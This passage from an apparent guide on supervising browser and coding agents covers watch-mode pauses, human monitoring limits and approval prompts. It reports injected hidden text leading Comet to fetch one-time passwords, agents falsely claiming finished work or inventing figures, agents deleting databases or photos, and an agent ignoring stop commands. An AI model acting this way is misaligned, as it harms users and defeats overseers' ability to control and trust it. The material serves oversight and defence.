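The earliest of the three observations is in *ChatGPT Operator*, a February 2025 post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Operator asked him to monitor what it was doing, including the text it typed and the buttons it clicked. He had tested mostly on GitHub and Outlook and could not tell which pages triggered the request. He guessed that OpenAI was using a classifier that looked for personal data on the screen, rather than a list of domain names. His post is the only one of the three that suggests watch mode ever covered GitHub. It is weak evidence because he does not tie the request to either site, and it may have come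 from Outlook, since OpenAI had already given email as an example of where watch mode applied.

On October 22, 2025, the day after Atlas launched, Willison tried its agent on GitHub and on an online banking site. He switched to another application, and the agent kept navigating. The bank result is more surprising because OpenAI had promised that Atlas would pause on "specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions". He described the test in one sentence, without naming the bank or saying whether he was signed in, which pages were open or how long he stayed away.

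The same week, Orland saw a notice in Gmail to keep the tab in view, which shows that Atlas had watch mode on at least one site within days of its launch. To learn whether the agent actually stopped, a user would have to leave the tab and then check what the agent had done in the meantime.

### Why the results might differ

Rehberger and Willison may have had different results on GitHub because they used different products. OpenAI could have chosen different sites for Atlas and Operator.

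In Atlas, a list of sites would explain why the agent required supervision in Gmail but not on GitHub. It would also explain why the agent didn't require supervision on the bank's site, if the list covered only some banks. But a classifier that examined the page could have produced the same results, because an inbox is full of names and private messages, whereas Willison may have had a public repository and a bank's home page open. For Operator, at least, the host name in its Gmail warning suggests a list.

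OpenAI may also have turned watch mode on for some users before others. This is plausible because Willison tested very early, but there is no direct evidence for it, and OpenAI did not mention watch mode in its notes on the first two Atlas updates.

Watch mode probably never started on either site when Willison tried it. Stuckey had said that it "alerts you to the sensitive nature of the site", and that alert should appear whether or not the user leaves. Willison was looking for signs of watch mode and reported none. Watch mode may instead have been on and working, if switching to another application did not count as leaving the tab, which was still the active one in its window.

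Nobody can settle the question by repeating the tests, because OpenAI has shut down Atlas and closed the Operator website.

Longer studies of current products have some of the same limits. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents from the user's side in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT agent's remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. But an agent that does this might still pause when the user leaves. Michael and Roesner also caution that the products are closed, change quickly and may behave differently from one run to the next.

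In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) call for independent evaluators to verify that safeguards in an agent's interface behave as expected. They point out that watch mode must detect all sensitive content, but becomes a nuisance if it starts too often. They also write that OpenAI's agents stop taking screenshots in watch mode, whereas OpenAI describes this only for takeover. Since even careful observers can confuse two safeguards, a tester should record exactly what the agent did.

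### A test for any agent with such a pause

A developer can run a more informative test in an afternoon. The agent's task should be harmless, read-only and long enough to walk away from, such as opening 40 issues in order and noting each title.

1. Sign in to a test account on the real site, with access to nothing valuable. Add invented names, addresses and messages, because a classifier may ignore an empty account.
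2. Write down the date, the product and its version, the operating system, the model, the subscription plan and the settings.
3. Run the task once without leaving, to learn the agent's normal pace and whether it pauses for other reasons.
4. Run it again, and leave in one way only once the agent reaches the fifth issue. Note the time and stay away for two minutes.
5. On returning, copy any message on the screen. Record the time of the agent's last action and the number of actions it took after the departure. Check whether it resumes by itself.
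6. Repeat this for each other way of leaving, and then on a site that the maker describes as sensitive.
7. Repeat the test after every update.

Ways of leaving include changing tabs, switching to another application with the agent's window still in view, minimising the window, locking the computer, and not touching the computer. If the agent works from a conversation, the user can also leave by opening a different one. A tester who switches application and minimises the window in the same trial will not know which stopped the agent. Two minutes may be too short to reach an inactivity limit, so the trial in which the tester doesn't touch the computer should last at least ten minutes and use a longer list of issues.

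The run in which the user doesn't look away matters because an agent that spends 20 seconds choosing its next step looks much like one that has paused. At one action every 4.5 seconds, an agent that doesn't pause would take about 26 actions in two minutes, so two minutes without any action would be hard to mistake for a delay.

The tester can't watch the agent once the tab is hidden, and opening its view on a second device might count as being present and spoil the trial. The browser's history may not help either, since OpenAI excluded the Atlas agent's page visits from it. The tester can still check the agent's own list of steps, if it shows times, and how far the agent has got in the task. If the agent was on issue 5 when the tester left the tab and on issue 31 two minutes later, it did not pause.

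*Can Agent Conquer Web?* (2025), a study of how well the Atlas agent played browser games, is a good model for recording a test. It gives the Atlas release and exact macOS version, and the researchers started every game with the same instruction and did not intervene. A tester should also note which tool the agent used, because a pause in one tool may not exist in another. ChatGPT may choose a connected app instead of the cloud browser, and Codex can switch between plugins, Chrome and its built-in browser during a task.

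Comparing the trials can separate explanations that the observations from 2025 could not.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The agent pauses in webmail but not on GitHub, after the same kind of departure | The pause does not cover GitHub |
| It pauses on GitHub's settings pages but not on its issues | The software looks at the full address or at the page's content |
| It pauses after a change of tab but not after a change of application | Switching applications does not count as leaving |
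| It pauses for one user but not for a colleague with the same version and settings | A staged release, or a difference between plans |
| It never pauses on any site | The product has no such pause, or someone has turned it off |

Frequent updates can make retesting a regular chore. OpenAI updated Atlas eight times between its launch and December 18, 2025. An agent in a remote browser can change without any update on the user's device, so it needs retesting at regular intervals, and certainly before a job in a sensitive account.

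### Recognising a silent failure

Users notice an unwanted pause at once because their work stops. When a pause fails to start, they see no warning or error message, just as on a site that needs no supervision. They can see the failure only afterwards, when the page has changed, the list of steps has entries from the time they were away, or the agent has finished a task that should have been paused. Someone who returns to find the work done may be pleased and not realise that a safeguard has failed.

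Michael and Roesner saw a different safeguard fail silently. They had set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The setting on the screen would not have revealed the failure, but a value in the browser's developer console confirmed that the request had gone through as one that needed no approval.

A pause can also appear to work when it doesn't. An agent might display a notice but still carry out actions it has already queued, so the test counts actions. It might also have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a sign-in page, a request for confirmation or, in Operator's case, its injection monitor. On January 23, 2025, Willison posted a screenshot in which that monitor had paused Operator on a meme generator because the user's own caption resembled an instruction to the agent. One button said "Mark safe and resume", whereas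 watch mode's said "Monitor task". A tester who recorded only that the agent had paused could have credited watch mode.

### How many trials are enough

If the agent keeps working each of the first few times the user looks away, the developer can stop testing and treat the site as one where the pause doesn't work. Showing that the pause starts reliably takes far longer.

Suppose the agent pauses in all 20 trials. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains how to find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a result. If the pause fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

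*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 trials, *p* is 13.9%, so a pause that fails about one time in seven could still pass the whole test. The rule of three gives a similar figure, 15%, but *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule only for more than 30 trials. That paper reminds surgeons that an operation may be dangerous even if it has led to no disasters so far.

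The table assumes three minutes per trial. The last column gives the chance that the pause would fail at least once in ten departures if the true failure rate were at the upper limit.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Testing time | Chance of a failure in ten departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 hour | 78% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 1.5 hours | 64% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 3 hours | 40% |
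| 299 | 1.0% | 15 hours | 10% |

Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes 299 trials without a failure. If the pause fails once, the total rises to 473. Few people would spend 15 hours on a result that the next update could make obsolete, but a company that builds its own agent could automate the trials.

The limits apply only to the conditions tested. Switching tabs 20 times does not show whether the pause starts when the user locks the computer. If the developer divides 20 trials equally among five ways of leaving, each gets four, and four trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%.

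Repeated trials may not be independent. If the software uses a list of sites to decide when to pause, the outcome on a given site will probably be the same every time, so repeating the trial adds almost nothing. If it uses a classifier, the pause may start on every settings page but never on an issue page. Either way, the developer learns more by varying the pages and accounts than by repeating one trial.

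### When the pause does not start

Some products have no pause to test. Auto browse in Chrome works in its own tab, and Google says a notification at the top of the browser tells the user when a step needs them. That would make little sense if the agent stopped whenever the user changed tabs. Codex can even work on a locked Mac. OpenAI says that if Codex detects someone using the keyboard or pointer there, it locks the Mac again and does not unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand, so the agent's work stops when someone starts using the Mac.

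With such products, or when a documented pause fails the test, the developer should assume that the agent will keep working whenever the user is away. OpenAI tells Codex users to stay present for account, security and credential settings, and says they can stop a task at any time. The developer should also test the stop button the same way as the pause, by counting the actions the agent takes after the click.

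Smaller jobs also help. If the developer asks for ten issues at a time, the agent finishes soon after they leave, and a misunderstanding affects ten issues instead of hundreds. Between supervised jobs, the developer can add github.com to the blocked sites in Codex or in the cloud browser's settings so a later background task cannot return to GitHub.

If the pause doesn't start when the maker's documentation says it should, the maker's support staff can use the test record to reproduce the fault. Until a retest succeeds, the developer should not leave the agent unattended in any account where they were relying on the pause.

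## What a person watching the agent can catch

Pausing the agent when the user looks away can only ensure that someone is there. To prevent harm, that person has to see the step, understand what it will do, judge that it is wrong, and stop it before it takes effect. Suppose the agent is about to paste private code into a comment on a public GitHub issue. The developer has to be looking at the comment box, recognise the code as private, realise that strangers could read it, and click stop before the agent clicks "Comment".

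### Seeing the step

An agent may read text that its user cannot see. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, tested Perplexity's Comet with instructions hidden in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, which browsers do not display. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the instructions, taking actions such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email. Someone watching could have seen only the browser opening an inbox when it should have been summarising a page. On GitHub, such actions might be harder to notice, because an agent that tidies issues has good reason to open one page after another.

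People also overlook text in plain view. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 38 of 39 people who did web tasks themselves, without an agent, accepted a privacy policy that contained malicious commands. People supervising an agent would probably skip the fine print too.

A person watching the screen cannot see some of an agent's actions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

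The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for looking at the page. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, the agent claimed at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs that it had finished, and it did not declare failure in any of the 71.

### Recognising that something is wrong

The few studies of people supervising web agents are small. None published so far appears to have tested whether people catch prompt injections while an agent is running live.

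Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing watch mode in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to show approval, or skip the task to object.

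On ten of the 16 sites, participants who watched Operator avoided the manipulation more often than those working alone. They did so equally often on four sites and less often on two. (Tang and colleagues write that 14 improved, which seems to include the four that stayed the same.) Much of the improvement may be due to Operator itself, which avoided 11 of the manipulations when it ran without a supervisor and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 sites, the people watching it avoided the manipulation 91% to 100% of the time. On the other five, where the outcome depended more on the person, their rates ranged from 25% to 82% and averaged 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervision therefore seems to have helped, but people still fell for nearly half of the manipulations on those five sites. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

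Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when watching the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants often avoided a manipulation they hadn't spotted because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. A developer who did the same on GitHub would also end many harmless runs. Participants could also pause the recording, so they never had to react before the agent took its next step.

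Ordinary mistakes can be harder to spot than manipulation because the steps behind them look sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of the child's ticket and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside the state, which affected the price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

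In a second study, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished work was correct, using three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a third study, participants using an improved checklist found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

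For the GitHub job, this suggests that the developer should compare each result with what the team wanted, not just watch the agent's clicks. Opening an issue, reading it and closing it as a duplicate looks the same whether or not the issue is a duplicate.

A larger experiment used a coding agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent's code sometimes had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. The researchers could trace where the rest went wrong:

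| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did more than run the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Participants missed the most defects when their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

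Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, which an input timer would count as absence.

### Stopping it in time

Even a watcher who recognises a harmful step needs time to react. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using a live web agent for 400 tasks. On the standard tasks, the agent took about seven steps in 93 seconds, or one every 13 seconds, which is long enough to read a short page and object. Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to break loops, and to add preferences they had not thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some took over before a step they feared the agent could not undo. Huq and colleagues planted no errors, so the share that participants missed is unknown.

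The faster an agent acts, the less time a person has to stop it. In 60 of the incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was doing most of the work on its own. For example, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people.

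A person may also react in time but find that the stop command doesn't work. A Meta employee saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her Gmail messages in bulk and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It kept going and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. The databases also cover chatbots and simpler products, and they include only reported failures, so none of these counts gives the rate for a browser agent.

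### How attention fades

Watching for rare events is tiring, and people detect fewer of them the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Reliable automation also leads to complacency, meaning that people check less because the system has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that practice alone did not overcome it. A developer who answers email beside the agent's window is dividing their attention in this way.

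Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of the same effect within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In interviews beforehand, one regular user of AI tools described checking the system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

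People who have experienced agent failures may not stay alert to them. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as less serious, and as a weaker reason to avoid delegating, than those who had not.

A team can look for signs that its attention is slipping. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether harder work gets no more review time than easier work, and whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. Its proposed remedies include rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. A developer working alone could keep supervised runs short and sort a few issues by hand before each one, which would also give them results to compare with the agent's.

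### The comparison with driving

Researchers have studied how drivers respond to the hands-on-the-wheel requirement that Willison likened to watch mode, and the results are not encouraging.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 drivers through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver ready to take over. If a sensor in the steering wheel detected too little force from the driver's hands, the car showed a reminder, then escalated its warnings, and could finally lock the driver out of Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in more than 12,000 miles, according to the news site Quartz. In about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register.

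Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, because drivers had learned to respond quickly to the first reminder. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that many drivers mastered the timing of the reminders, and that some used this to continue distracting activities. Counting only escalated warnings would have made these drivers look more attentive. Users of watch mode could adapt similarly by working on a second screen.

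General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check where they are looking. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports on an IIHS survey of 600 regular users of three driving systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise owners said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Because the survey measured attitudes, it doesn't show whether a camera keeps drivers' eyes on the road better than a wheel sensor. But it suggests that a stricter check doesn't necessarily make people feel more responsible.

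Regulators have also found steering-wheel checks inadequate. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, concluded in 2024 that the system for keeping drivers engaged in Tesla's Autopilot was too weak for how much the car let them delegate. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled all its models with Autopilot in December 2023 to improve the warnings and controls. After further crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

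Some differences between browser agents and cars favour watch mode. A browser agent can pause as soon as the user looks away, usually with little disruption, whereas a car cannot safely stop that abruptly and has to warn its driver first. The agent therefore doesn't need to keep working during even a short absence. Many of its mistakes can also be reversed. For example, a developer who notices a wrong label ten minutes late can still correct it.

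In other ways, the watcher's job is harder than the driver's. Drivers can see most hazards and can brake or steer in response. The person watching an agent may not be able to see the text that misled it, and an attacker can design that text to escape notice. Drivers also have their own safety as a reason to pay attention, yet many still looked away.

### How experienced users supervise

The best usage data come from coding tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20% of their sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared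 with about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some of the increase in interruptions comes from turning off approvals, because interrupting is then the only way to object during a turn. Users might turn off approvals because they trust Claude more, or because of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

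The data do not show whether experienced users catch more harmful actions, because Anthropic did not measure how many they missed. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People were also less involved in complex tasks, which are probably the hardest to supervise. In a separate sample of requests from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

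Habits from supervising coding agents may not suit a signed-in browser. Programmers can usually inspect an agent's changes and restore an earlier version before anyone else uses the code, but a comment on GitHub is public as soon as the agent posts it. Programmers also have other chances to control an agent. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it while it ran and reviewed the results.

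### Estimating the share of harmful steps stopped

The chance that a watcher stops a harmful step is the product of three probabilities:

*P*(stopped) = *P*(seen) × *P*(recognised, if seen) × *P*(stopped in time, if recognised)

To apply this to GitHub, suppose that:

- the developer sees 70% of single steps, and 90% of changes that take four steps;
- the developer recognises 40% of subtle harmful steps and 90% of obvious ones;
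- judging a step and clicking stop takes between 3 and 11 seconds, with every time in that range equally likely;
- the developer can tell what the agent is about to do as soon as the page is ready, and the stop button works at once.

Only the 40% figure is based on a study, in which Dissanayake's participants fixed 39% of hidden defects. They were checking code at their own pace, so the figure may be too high for someone supervising an agent live.

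| Harmful action | Time to react | Seen | Recognised | Stopped in time | Share stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting private code, by a script that acts every half second | 0.5 seconds | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Posting private code, at 4.5 seconds per action | 4.5 seconds | 70% | 40% | 19% | 5% |
| Posting private code, at 13 seconds per action | 13 seconds | 70% | 40% | 100% | 28% |
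| Deleting the repository, in four actions of 4.5 seconds | 18 seconds | 90% | 90% | 100% | 81% |

The pause helps by making the developer more likely to see each step. Without it, a developer might stay for only a fifth of the job and see 14% of the steps instead of 70%. At 13 seconds per action, the developer would then stop about 6% of leaks. With the pause, the developer would stop 28%, about five times as many, but the other 72% would still get through.

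The developer has more chances to catch a repeated mistake. Suppose the agent applies the same wrong label to one issue after another, and the developer has a 28% chance of noticing each time. If those chances are independent, the chance of noticing within ten issues is 96%. But someone who accepts the first wrong label will probably accept the tenth for the same reason. If the developer either recognises this type of mistake or doesn't, the chance cannot exceed 40%, however many issues the agent relabels.

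When an agent takes 4.5 seconds per action, a person watching it would stop 5% of leaks. That share would rise to 7.5% if the person never looked away, to 10.5% if they recognised twice as many harmful steps, and to 28% if they had enough time to react. A developer who wants to catch single harmful clicks therefore gains most from an agent that waits before making them.

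## Requiring approval before consequential actions

If an agent asks before posting a comment, the developer can take as long as they need to read the comment. This prevents a leak only if the agent asks at the right moment and the developer reads the request before answering.

### How a request comes about

A request for confirmation can come from the model, from a second system that checks its actions, or from a fixed rule. Most products combine these.

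For Operator, OpenAI relied mainly on the model to ask for approval. It sorted actions by their potential harm and how easily they could be reversed, then trained the model to ask before finalising those that change something in the world, such as sending an email. In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped training a single policy on when to ask into the model. Its newer models instead follow a written policy in their instructions, which OpenAI can update quickly. Companies that build on the models can make them ask more or less often, but OpenAI did not offer ordinary users that choice at the time.

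A model trained to request approval can do so only if it recognises which click is consequential. That is easy when the page has a "Send" or "Place order" button, but many pages save changes without one. Two of Operator's five serious errors were bulk removals of email labels, which have no final step like pressing "Send". GitHub applies a label to an issue without a "Save" button, so the agent would have to request approval before selecting the label.

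Prompt injection is another weakness, because text that causes the model to copy private code may also cause it to skip asking for permission.

A separate check avoids some of this. In Chrome, a second model reviews each action that Gemini proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. Parker explains that this model receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered page content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. But because it has less information, it would probably let the agent close a live issue as a duplicate. If it keeps rejecting actions, Gemini can return control to the user.

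The check in Anthropic's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check has stopped several actions inside the company, including an attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. But in a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

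In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push that overwrites its history.

Fixed rules are harder to manipulate. Nothing written on a web page can change Chrome's list of sensitive sites, for example. But a rule covers only the cases its author anticipated. A company building its own agent could require approval for every click on GitHub's page for managing collaborators. That would catch an invitation made on the page, but not one that a script sent directly to GitHub with an access token.

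### How often agents ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have (its recall) and went ahead without asking in about one in twelve. The 92% is an average, and each category had only about 30 tasks, so the model could have often failed to ask in one category without lowering the average much.

ChatGPT agent had a recall of 91.0%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Recall was higher on actions that OpenAI classed as critical, at 100% for editing permissions and completing financial transactions, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications. Editing permissions is the closest of these to inviting a collaborator on GitHub, although OpenAI's example was a document in cloud storage. OpenAI did not say how many cases it tested. If it tested 50, an agent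 that fails to ask as much as 6% of the time could plausibly still get a perfect score.

OpenAI introduced an improved test with GPT-5.4 Thinking and used the same three categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | General actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
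| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Because the test changed, these figures don't show whether the newer models ask more reliably than Operator did. On the new test, recall for general actions never exceeded 94%. If misses were independent, an agent with 94% recall would ask before all ten steps of a job that needed ten confirmations about 54% of the time.

Recall also leaves out unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would soon stop reading.

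### How much harm the requests prevent

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. The estimate may be based on the recall figure, or give more weight to severe errors. It can't be a simple count of the five serious errors, because preventing four would be 80% and preventing all five 100%.

OpenAI published a more direct comparison for GPT-6 Astra. The company gave several models tasks in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. It counted harmful outcomes with and without the written confirmation policy.

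| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

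The policy cut Sol's harmful outcomes by 57%, well short of the 90% estimated for Operator, though these tasks were deliberately difficult. It made little difference to Astra, which caused fewer harmful outcomes to begin with. For both models, it worked better against unauthorised transactions than against data leaks. A payment usually has an obvious final step, whereas an agent can leak data while filling in an ordinary form. This weakness matters for the GitHub job, where one of the worst outcomes is a routine comment that contains private code.

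A separate automatic check helped Sol more than the policy did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from another computer-use safety test, with and without Auto-review, a second model that examines risky actions before they run. Auto-review cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. The two tests have different baselines, so the comparison with the policy is only rough.

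### What current products ask about

Makers of browser agents disagree about which actions are consequential. The table lists their stated rules, which do not guarantee that the agent will ask for approval.

| Product | What needs approval | What the agent leaves to the user or refuses | Settings that affect the requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment | Some final steps, depending on the website | OpenAI lists none for actions; "always allow" removes only the question about new websites |
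| Claude in Chrome | Every action under "manually approve"; in any mode, changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering sensitive information | Purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions | "Allow all for this website", "automatically approve" and "skip all approvals" |
| Gemini in Chrome | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events and opening sensitive financial or health sites | Final payments, terms of service and new accounts | Google lists none |
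| Microsoft Copilot Studio (preview) | Steps for which the agent needs confirmation or more information | Not specified | The human supervision settings name the reviewer |

Under these rules, the number of approval requests for the tidying job would vary widely. A closed issue is easy to reopen, so the cloud browser would probably close all forty without asking. Gemini might ask forty times, because each closure changes data. However, Google warns that Gemini may even complete a purchase without permission. Claude would ask at least forty times under "manually approve", but probably seldom or never under "automatically approve".

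Even under "manually approve", a developer can turn off most of Claude's requests for approval with one click by choosing "Allow all for this website" at the third issue.

Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about the least restrictive mode, "skip all approvals". It says that changing permission settings needs explicit approval in every mode, but also that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in this one. A developer shouldn't rely on getting an approval request in that mode.

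Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, emails the approval request to a designated reviewer. According to Microsoft, the reviewer is normally the person who made the computer-use tool. They can follow a link to a record of what the agent has done, then answer "Yes" or "No". If nobody answers before the time limit, the run stops. The tool's maker may know little about the repository the agent is working on, so a company using this for GitHub should make sure the reviewer can tell whether a change is right.

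Neither the cloud browser nor Copilot Studio takes the action if the user doesn't reply. The cloud browser waits, which lets the user answer hours later but leaves the job unfinished. Copilot Studio ends the run, perhaps with half the issues closed. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI says that if the user doesn't reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits on consequential decisions. This depends on Astra recognising which decisions are consequential.

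### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. The best figures come from Claude Code, whose original default mode required approval for every file change and shell command (a text instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 93% of requests according to an earlier Anthropic post, and 97% according to the August 2026 post.

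Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

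Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve a command would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

These testers had less reason to be careful than a developer guarding a real repository, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a live issue wrongly marked as a duplicate would be much harder to spot.

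Many Claude Code users go further and remove approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips these requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

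### The risk that remains

How much protection confirmations give depends on both the agent and the user:

Remaining risk = original risk × (1 − share of serious errors the agent asks about × share of those requests the user refuses)

Operator made five serious errors in 100 tasks, so a 90% reduction leaves 1 in 200 tasks. Suppose the reduction comes from the agent asking before 90% of serious errors and the user refusing every time. If the user instead approves half of those requests without reading them, confirmations stop only 45% of the errors. The remaining risk is 5% × (1 − 0.45) = 2.75%, or about 1 task in 36.

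| Share of bad requests the user refuses | Serious errors that remain | Expected number in 200 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
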